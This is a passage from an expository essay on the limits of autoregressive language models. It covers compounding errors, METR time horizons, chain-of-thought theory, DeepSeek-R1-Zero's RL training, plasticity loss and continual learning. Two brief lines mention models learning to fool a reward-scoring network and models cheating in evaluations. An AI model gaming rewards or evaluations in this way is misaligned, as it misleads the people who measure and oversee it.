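They expect $e_{\text{non}}$, the error rate on non-key tokens, to approach zero as context accumulates, so reliability would depend almost entirely on the key tokens. They also cite a study in which only about 9% of tokens depended on distant context.

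The decline is still exponential unless $k$ also grows more slowly than $n$. Suppose that $e_{\text{key}}$ is 0.01 and the other tokens are never wrong. If 9% of tokens are key, 1,000 tokens include 90 key tokens, and the chance of a correct answer is 40%. At 10,000 tokens there are 900 key tokens, and the chance falls to about 1 in 8,500. But if the number of key tokens stops at 90, the chance stays at 40% however long the text gets. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that key tokens do become rarer as a text gets longer, but a fixed share of 9% would mean that their number grows in proportion to its length. They ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured the three quantities together on one benchmark.

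They also point out that taking the most common of several answers improved results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points, and argue that this couldn't happen if errors compounded. But it could happen if each attempt had a 37% chance of being right and the wrong answers were all different, because the right answer would usually still be the most common one.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, a version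 of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would have been 86%.

So the error rate was not constant, but it rose as the task went on, and LeCun's critics needed it to fall. Part of the rise came from length alone, since accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones.

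### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The rest of the rise came from the mistakes themselves. Sinha and colleagues inserted artificial histories in which a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share increased. They call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict likely text will predict more mistakes after a page full of them. Larger models had longer horizons but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

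An earlier experiment had found a similar effect in multiplication. The last digit of 592 × 392 is 4 because 2 × 2 is 4, so the other digits of the answer aren't needed to find it. But when Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, the models assigned a much higher probability to the correct last digit when they were given the correct digits before it. For products of two five-digit numbers, the average probability rose from 0.13 to 0.43 in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

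Errors are clearly not independent, then, but this weakens LeCun's formula less than it may appear to. Suppose a model gets one token in 1,000 wrong on average, but its errors come in clusters of ten. A cluster then begins only once in 10,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token answer has about a 90% chance of containing no errors, compared with 37% if the same number of errors occurred independently. But the answers that do go wrong contain more errors, which makes them harder to repair.

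Self-conditioning was also not permanent. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by the mistakes in their history, and they could do far more additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions in one turn when it had to answer immediately, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These numbers are the lengths at which a model still succeeds half the time, so by LeCun's formula GPT-5 got roughly one addition in 3,000 wrong.

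### What repair does to the arithmetic

Suppose again that one token in 1,000 is a mistake, but the model corrects 99% of its mistakes. Only one token in 100,000 then does lasting damage, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 99% of the time instead of 37%. The chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, reaching 37% at 100,000 tokens. This exponential decline disappears only if every mistake stays correctable. In the last column below, each later token has a one-in-ten chance of correcting the text.

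| Tokens | No repair | 99% of slips repaired | Every slip stays repairable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 99% |

The last column levels off because slips and repairs eventually become equally frequent. To test which pattern real systems follow, Miranda proposes giving a model problems of increasing length and a program that checks its work, such as the proof checker Lean, then seeing whether the no-repair curve or one with repair fits the results better. He has not yet published results from this test.

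Models can repair at least some mistakes. In the replies to *Contra LeCun*, the writer Gwern pointed out that a model reasoning in text may reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so its chance of being wrong can go down as the text gets longer. The defender of LeCun's argument conceded this, but said that the longer a model's text gets, the less probable it is as a piece of human writing. His derivation of this is probably right, but improbable text can still be correct, as with a valid proof written in a style that no mathematician would use.

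Even with checking, mistakes can accumulate over a long task. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a system that checks each step, retries any step that fails, and builds on the first version that passes. If 1% of steps are wrong and the checker catches 95% of those without rejecting any correct ones, a 100-step task would succeed 37% of the time without the checker and 95% of the time with it. At 1,000 steps, the success rate with the checker falls to 60%. More retries won't help, because the remaining failures come from wrong steps that the checker accepted.

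In general, to guarantee success with probability $1-\delta$ over $N$ steps, the share of accepted steps that are wrong must be below

$$1-(1-\delta)^{1/N}$$

For 95% reliability, this is about 1 in 2,000 for 100 steps and 1 in 20,000 for 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues describe this as a worst-case guarantee. A system that can find and fix earlier mistakes could work with a less accurate checker. Their experiments don't test the guarantee directly.

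Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defends a stronger limit, part of which comes from missing information. If someone asks for a poem that her brother will love but says nothing about him, no model can reliably write it. This is equally true of a system that produces the whole poem at once, so missing information is no reason to abandon word-by-word generation.

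Majumdar also proves that reliability falls at least exponentially with length, without assuming that errors are independent. However, the proof relies on the two disputed premises, that every step carries at least some fixed risk of an unacceptable error and that later tokens never undo an earlier error. The paper also shows that a checker able to correct the text would slow the decline. Majumdar expects this to work better for code, where an error such as a missing bracket shows up close to where it was made, than for poetry, whose quality depends on the whole.

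### Time horizons as a test on whole tasks

It's hard to measure $e$ directly, since someone would have to decide for every token whether the answer was still salvageable. It's easier to measure success on whole tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. Mistakes that the model corrects before the end of a task don't count against it.

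GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both write one token at a time. GPT-4, released ten days before the NYU debate, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, roughly 200 times as long.

Sinha and colleagues explain how modest-looking improvements could produce such growth. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and can't repair mistakes, the number of steps it completes with success rate $s$ is

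$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

LeCun's own formula, solved for length, gives a model with 99% accuracy per step an even chance of completing 69 steps, and a model with 99.9% accuracy an even chance of completing 693. The feasible task becomes ten times as long, though a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point. LeCun's defender in *Contra LeCun* complained that halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", would merely double the length of coherent text. But in METR's January figures the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, so under this formula developers had been halving the error rate about four times a year.

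The tasks also show that the rate of unrepaired errors must already be low. If a model writes 100,000 tokens on a long task and succeeds half the time, $e$ in LeCun's formula would be about 7 per million tokens.

### Is the risk of failure constant?

Toby Ord, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), applied the exponential idea to METR's tasks. In his constant-hazard model, an agent that has got this far has the same chance of failing in the next minute of work as in any other minute, where a minute means the amount a skilled person would do in that time. Success then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. For a task of length $t$ and a 50% horizon of $T_{50}$, it is

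$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives $t = T_{50}\log_2(1/0.8)$, or about $0.32\,T_{50}$. So the 80% horizon should be roughly a third of the 50% horizon, whatever the model. METR published both for the following models, using its original set of tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
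| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 52 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |

Ord's model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well but Claude Opus 4.5 poorly. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, only 9% of its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If it had failed at a constant rate that gave it 80% success at 27 minutes, it would have completed about 9% of tasks as long as its 50% horizon, rather than the 50% on METR's curve. Its success rate therefore fell more slowly between those two lengths than a constant failure rate would imply.

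One possible reason is that the risk falls during a task, perhaps because an agent that has understood the problem and set up its tests can catch its later mistakes. The other is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If a fifth of tasks at every length required something the model couldn't do, its success rate would never exceed 80%, even if it made no mistakes on the rest. METR's success rates fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require running the same task many times and recording when each attempt went wrong.

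On either explanation, the 50% horizon is a poor guide for anyone who needs reliable work. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 it more than doubled, while the 80% horizon went from 25 minutes to 27. (Other measures of how reliably agents perform point to further problems.)

METR has warned against reading too much into its longest measurements. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the 9% is very uncertain. Both horizons also come from a single fitted curve, so they are sensitive to its shape. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR made a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. By May it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it called any measurement above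 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Models that cheat in evaluations can distort the results further.

### The part of the argument that survives

LeCun was right that training can reduce the error rate without eliminating it, and that small errors add up over a long run, but wrong that this doomed models that write word by word. His argument still holds when nobody repairs the errors. If a job has 10,000 steps that matter and must succeed 99% of the time with no one watching, the system can leave only about one step in a million wrong. At one in 1,000, an excellent rate for a person checking invoices, it would have less than an even chance of getting past step 693.

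That requirement has little to do with tokens. The planner LeCun prefers also builds predictions on earlier predictions, and its errors would accumulate too if it carried out a long plan without observing the results. Like the cart on the rough floor, it limits these errors by planning again after each action. A language model does much the same when it runs its program after each change and reads the error messages. Both have trouble when no feedback reveals a mistake, as when an agent misreads a contract on the first day of a month-long job and every later document is consistent with the misreading.

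## Deliberate reasoning and planning

In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) argued that deep learning could do what Kahneman calls system 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, but couldn't yet do system 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate.

System 1 tasks are intuitive and habitual, such as recognising a face or driving home on a familiar road. System 2 tasks are done consciously, step by step, such as long division or planning a route through a strange city. Bengio's slides put "current DL" under system 1 and "future DL" under system 2, so he expected deep learning to become able to reason. But he doubted that scaling alone would be enough, as in the later Turing lecture.

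Bengio's main remedy was to use attention as a bottleneck. A network would hold a large "unconscious" state, and attention would pick out a few elements at a time to form what he called a "conscious thought". He expected this to help because much useful knowledge involves very few things. For example, "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very little but is nearly always right. He also wanted networks made of separate modules that could recombine in new situations, as when someone trapped in a car breaks the window with a headrest. Finally, he wanted to train networks on how well they adapt when something changes. He argued that most changes have one local cause, so a network that represented causes separately would need only a few examples to adjust. According to AIhub's account of a similar talk two months later, he also wanted to keep symbolic AI's ability to recombine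 concepts without its hand-written rules.

Deep learning did move on to system 2 tasks, but mostly not in the way Bengio proposed. Attention was already central to the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Developers got much of the improvement by having models write out their reasoning, without Bengio's special modules. The written text works a little like his bottleneck, because the words a model has written are the only results it can feed back into the network's first layer.

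### A fixed amount of computation per token

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun called language models' reasoning "very, very primitive" because they spend the same amount of computation on every token. A model with 70 billion weights does roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. If it has to answer yes or no straight after reading the question, it does the same amount of work to decide whether a 300-digit number is prime as to decide whether it is even, while a person would spend much longer on the first question.

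He also complained that language models don't search. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), he described reasoning as a search among possible answers, much as a chess player searches through moves and replies for the move most likely to win. In his view, a pure language model never compares possible answers with a goal.

LeCun would rather have a system that answers by optimisation:

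1. A network gives every pair of question and answer a number, which is zero if the answer is good and larger if it is bad.
2. The system starts with a rough internal representation of an answer.
3. Backpropagation shows how to change the representation to make the number smaller, and the system repeats this as often as the question requires.
4. A simple language model puts the result into words.

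This is planning over a world model, except that the system plans an answer instead of actions. LeCun pointed out that developers already train a network for the first step, scoring answers, when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they use that network only during training.

Theorists have made the argument about computation precise. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces a token, however long the input is. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports that an idealised transformer that has to answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, though the layers get wider as the input grows.

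Suppose someone rearranges five cups again and again, and you have to say where each cup ends up. Theorists widely believe that this problem is outside TC⁰ if the list of rearrangements can be any length, as Zhiyuan Li and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). But a model that writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement only has to apply one rearrangement at a time. With $T$ written steps, it can do about $T$ computations in a row.

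The number of steps matters a great deal. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved most of the following results in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), again for idealised transformers:

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about $\log n$ | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything solvable in time proportional to $n$, and nothing that needs more than about $n^2$ |
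| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

LeCun's premise is therefore correct, and it probably limits a model that has to answer at once, though nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class in the last row. But he also said that total computation is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer, so a model can do more computation by writing more. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist, as the hand-set weights did for exclusive-or. Someone still had to find a way to train a model to use the extra tokens well.

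### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

In 2022 researchers found that models solved more problems when the prompt contained worked solutions, or just the words "Let's think step by step". OpenAI then used RL to train o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length, but it didn't publish the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it with RL alone, without first showing it any examples of human reasoning. Each training step for this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went as follows:

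1. The model received 32 questions, from subjects such as mathematics and programming, and wrote 16 attempts at each. The instructions told it to reason first and then answer.
2. A program checked whether each final answer was correct, or whether the code passed its tests. An attempt also earned a reward for using the right format.
3. The training software compared the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

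$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

4. Training made the tokens in attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those in attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. It limited how far a single update could go, and penalised the model for straying too far from a recent version of itself.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and ignore the reward for format. Each right attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every attempt has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

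DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. It tracked progress on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. Both final scores were well above the average for human competitors. The model's attempts also became much longer during training, although nobody rewarded length, and it started to write "wait" and go back over earlier steps. Some of the competition problems may have been in the text the model had learned to predict, but that was equally true when it scored 15.6%.

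### From school competitions to research mathematics

Progress since then has been very fast. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI, with definite answers that a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems could no longer tell the best models apart.

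The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 in June 2026, with 43 problems instead of 50. The corrections explain very little of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the others.

Models have also got much better at planning. In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested models on problems about stacking blocks into a required arrangement. The best ordinary language model solved 63%, and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98%. When the researchers replaced the words for blocks and moves with unrelated ones, ordinary models solved almost none and o1-preview solved 53%. A conventional planning program could solve every problem in a fraction of a second. A year later, Augusto Corrêa and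 colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many planning-competition problems as LAMA, a well-known planning program. GPT-5 still solved fewer problems when the words were disguised, which suggests that it relied partly on familiar language, but the drop was smaller than for earlier models.

### Are these still language models?

LeCun still holds that LLMs "absolutely cannot" plan, as he put it in an interview quoted by New Savanna (2026). Brown University (2026) reports that he was still recommending world models for planning in April 2026. In his conversation with Manyika, he explained the success of reasoning systems by saying that some of them produce many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best. The two agreed that this is a form of search, which LeCun called very primitive, and he said that such systems are "no longer pure LLMs".

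This fairly describes some systems, but not R1-Zero. It scored 77.9% with single attempts, written one token at a time, and used no second network to choose between attempts. It needed the program that checked answers only during training. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo made this point about DeepSeek's models on his blog, antirez, and concluded that "Reasoning models are just LLMs".

LeCun could reply that a model trained on rewards isn't pure either. If a pure LLM is one that has learned only by predicting text, the 15.6% supports his view, but his claim is then much narrower and hardly applies to chatbots, which developers have trained with RL since the first version of ChatGPT. If a pure LLM is any network that writes one token after another, R1-Zero is a counterexample. In 2024 LeCun had told Fridman that a system able to put more effort into harder problems would not work by autoregressive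 prediction. Less than a year later, DeepSeek published an autoregressive model that puts more effort into harder problems.

LeCun may still be right about efficiency. He said that generating many answers and choosing the best is wasteful because the system has to run the whole language model for every candidate, whereas his method would gradually improve a single answer. But his method needs a network that can rate an answer to any question, and he has not published a system of this kind that matches language models at mathematics.

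Some theoretical work supports LeCun's view that reasoning shouldn't have to pass through words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which send their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. In theory, they can do any deterministic computation that written reasoning can do in the same number of steps, and more when the number of steps is very small. But a looped transformer doesn't search for an answer that minimises a cost, so it would meet only half of LeCun's demand.

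### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $N$ discs, this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves.

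"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles and wrote less, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped.

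Alex Lawsen replied in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. His best objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs of people cannot cross safely in a boat that holds three, but the researchers counted these cases as failures by the models. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers, and that they succeeded when he asked for a program that would print the moves.

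The objection that the models ran out of room is weaker. Solving the puzzle with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, or perhaps 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. The program isn't strong evidence of reasoning either, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. Lawsen later said that he had meant the comment as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

A better explanation for the failures with ten discs is the build-up of errors that LeCun described, because one wrong move makes the whole list wrong. In late 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues avoided this by asking a language model for one move at a time and having several copies vote on each move. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. They had supplied the strategy, so the experiment did not test whether the system could find a plan itself.

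The river-crossing results are harder to dismiss. With three pairs, the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, yet a model that could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi went wrong after about four. Lawsen points out that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, but here that counts against the model, because it failed on a puzzle with a short solution. Shojaee's team suspected that examples of this puzzle were rare on the web. If so, the model failed to generalize, and longer reasoning didn't overcome that.

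### Does RL add abilities or bring out old ones?

Yang Yue and colleagues asked in 2025 whether RL gives a model any reasoning ability that it didn't already have. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

On a test with two problems, a model might solve problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2% before RL. After RL, it might solve A in 80% of attempts and never solve B.

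| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 6% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 40% | 50% |

Yue's team compared RL-trained models with the original models in several model families. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the originals solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that RL mostly increases how often a model produces solutions it could already reach. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning did add new solutions.

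DeepSeek's training loop, which has the model attempt each problem 16 times, suggests why this could happen. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, all 16 will fail about 72% of the time, and it will learn nothing from them. Training on other problems may then make the successful approach even rarer.

Pass@k rewards lucky guesses. Someone who picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have a 64% chance of getting an AIME problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue's team read some of the successful attempts at hard problems and found valid reasoning in most of them. However, when Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct, the RL-trained model stayed ahead even at large values of $k$.

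Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia gave a more direct reply with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including many logic puzzles. On some tasks where the original model failed every attempt, the trained model usually succeeded. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@128 fell, as Yue's team would have predicted. So RL can apparently either widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve, depending on the task and the length of training.

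Failing every attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. After 256 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. A language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so its pass@k approaches 100% on any problem as $k$ grows, even if its weights are random. Saying that an ability was "already there" therefore means little without saying how many attempts the model would have needed. If it would have needed a million, and nobody could check that many answers, RL has in practice created a new ability.

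The dispute matters for LeCun's and Sutton's views because, if RL only selects among solutions the pretrained model can already produce, the pretraining data limit what reasoning models can do. The experiments used fairly small models, and companies rarely release the pretrained versions of their best models. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can find out how many Tier 4 problems Astra would have solved in 1,000 attempts before RL.

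### Work that no program can check

R1-Zero learned from questions whose answers a program could check, and FrontierMath tests models on the same kind of question. R1-Zero did much worse at writing and general questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To fix these problems, DeepSeek built R1 with further training, some of which used a neural network to score how helpful the answers were. DeepSeek used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage, so that the model had less chance to learn to fool the scoring network.

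Research is harder to score than mathematics problems or helpful replies, because someone has to judge whether the experiments were worth doing and whether they support the conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

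This fits the idea that models reason best where developers can check the answers, but two papers can't establish it. Both models are older than Astra. The authors also knew how they had answered the questions themselves, which may have made them harder to satisfy. Nobody asked them to judge other human researchers' attempts for comparison.

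## Learning after training has ended

Developers normally finish training a language model before releasing it. The weights then stay fixed, so nothing the model works out in a conversation changes the network. Sutton thinks this is a basic mistake. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said people never used to need the term "continual learning" (learning that goes on during use) because all learning was continual.

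### The big world hypothesis

Sutton's argument against language models goes as follows:

1. The world is far larger than any agent that has to act in it.
2. So nobody can teach an agent in advance everything it will need.
3. The agent must learn the rest on the job, as a new employee learns what a client likes and how the company works.
4. A language model's weights don't change while people use it.
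5. So a different kind of system will replace language models.

Patel makes the strongest claim in the introduction to his interview with Sutton, where he says that developers will need a new architecture however much they scale up. Sutton himself was less definite, saying he expected systems that learn from experience to do much better.

The first premise is the "big world hypothesis", which Sutton developed with Khurram Javed, his former doctoral student. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* defines it as the claim that, for many problems, the world is multiple orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy. Sutton finds this obvious because the world contains many other agents.

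An agent that can't represent everything has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on its current situation. Suppose an agent can store only one straight line, and the truth is the curve $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 10. The best line for the whole range has a typical error of about 7.5. If the agent only needs values of $x$ between 3 and 4 this month, it can fit a line to that stretch with a typical error of about 0.07. If it needs values between 8 and 9 next month, it gains by fitting a new line, even though the curve hasn't changed. But it has to discard the old line to store the new one. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) describes this trade-off between taking in and discarding information.

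A model with a trillion weights has plenty of room for the knowledge one person's job requires, so limited storage may matter less for it. But it can't have learned before its release what a client decided last Tuesday. That limit is enough to support the second and third premises.

Sonya Huang of Sequoia objected that developers can generate unlimited synthetic data, and that several companies train driverless cars mainly in simulators. Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they didn't match the real world. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, someone would first have to work out what to simulate. He is right that a simulator needs correcting from experience, but engineers can correct one simulator for thousands of cars, so each car doesn't necessarily have to learn for itself.

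### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers could keep training a model while people use it. One danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills because different skills share weights. For example, a network that outputs $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and was trained to give 2 for the input (1, 1) might have the weights (1, 1). Suppose it is then trained only on a new example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so gradient descent changes only $w_1$, which rises to 3. The network now gives the right answer for the new input, but it gives 4 instead of 2 for the old one.

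The weights (3, −1) would get both examples right, but training didn't find them because the error no longer included the old example. The usual remedy, replay, mixes old examples with the new ones, but this requires keeping the old data. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, using a network that learned to add one to small numbers and lost the skill when they taught it to add two.

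Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a large model on a single new example still harms its earlier knowledge. Sutton called the problem "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size and have the network learn those step sizes, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists learned step sizes among the features of Sutton's proposed alternative to current systems. Every component of that alternative learns continually.

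### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its plasticity, or ability to learn new things. This is different from forgetting, which affects what it already knew. The main evidence comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a 2024 Nature paper by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues.

The team turned ImageNet into a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network had to tell apart a different pair of the 1,000 categories, such as cats and houses. It trained on 600 small pictures from each category, going through them 250 times, and the researchers then tested it on 100 others from each. Before each task they reset the weights of the two output units to zero but kept all the other weights. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy would mean that the network was getting worse at learning.

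The network got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was near or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%. Guessing would score 50%, so the network could still learn something, but its hidden layers no longer gave it an advantage. The linear network couldn't decline this way because resetting its output weights gave it a fresh start on every task.

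Other experiments produced the same pattern. In one, a network learned to recognise 5 categories of picture, then 10, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but after 40 categories it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. It kept practising the old categories throughout, so forgetting couldn't explain why it fell behind.

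In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by RL. It did well until the researchers changed the friction of the floor, and then got worse with each further change. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps. After 20 million steps it was failing every time.

This happens partly because units die. The most common type of hidden unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If the sum is negative for every example, the slope for each incoming weight is zero, so training can't revive the unit. In a series of 800 tasks with scrambled pictures of digits, up to a quarter of the units died. The weights also grew, and the remaining units became more alike.

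### Continual backpropagation

The repair that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, adds a small step to ordinary training:

1. Update the weights by backpropagation as usual.
2. Keep a running average of each hidden unit's usefulness, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
3. Every so often, replace the least useful unit. Its incoming weights get new random values, and its outgoing weights become zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does.
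4. Protect the new unit from replacement until it has had time to learn something.

In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaced only about one unit every 200 updates. This was enough to keep the network learning on the ImageNet tasks and to remove the deficit on the 100 categories. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, the algorithm kept the walking robot improving throughout the experiment when the friction was constant.

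The paper concludes that gradient descent isn't enough and that lasting learning needs a random element. But the penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, by itself kept the network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. The penalty worked less well on the scrambled digits and the robot, so randomness evidently helps, though the experiments don't show that it is always necessary.

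The experiments also don't show how much plasticity a large language model would lose. The networks were small, and the researchers say a systematic study of language models would cost too much. On the scrambled digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. The experiments didn't test whether continual backpropagation prevents forgetting, either. Sutton's claim of a cure therefore goes further than the Nature results. He also has a commercial interest in the claim. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he and Javed have started a company to build agents that learn on their own.

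### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe what they want instead. David Silver, another of Sutton's former students, led the work on AlphaGo. They think that human data can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman in important fields, and that high-quality data are running out. Their agents would differ from chatbots in four ways:

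- **Streams.** An agent would live through months or years of continuous experience. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep and exercise over many months and change its advice.
- **Actions and observations.** It would use computers, sensors or robots directly, as well as talking to people.
- **Grounded rewards.** Its reward would come from what its actions caused. An expert who rates a recipe without cooking it may reject a good one, whereas a user can report how the cake tasted.
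- **Reasoning.** It would test its ideas against the world, and might find ways of thinking that don't use human language.

Users would still choose the goals. If someone asked for help getting fitter, a network could turn their heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and the network could later be adjusted based on how satisfied they were.

An agent of this kind may wait months to find out whether it has succeeded, but temporal difference learning lets it learn in the meantime. If $V(s)$ is the total future reward that its value function predicts from state $s$, the agent computes an error after each step:

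$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. It then moves $V(s)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the better estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

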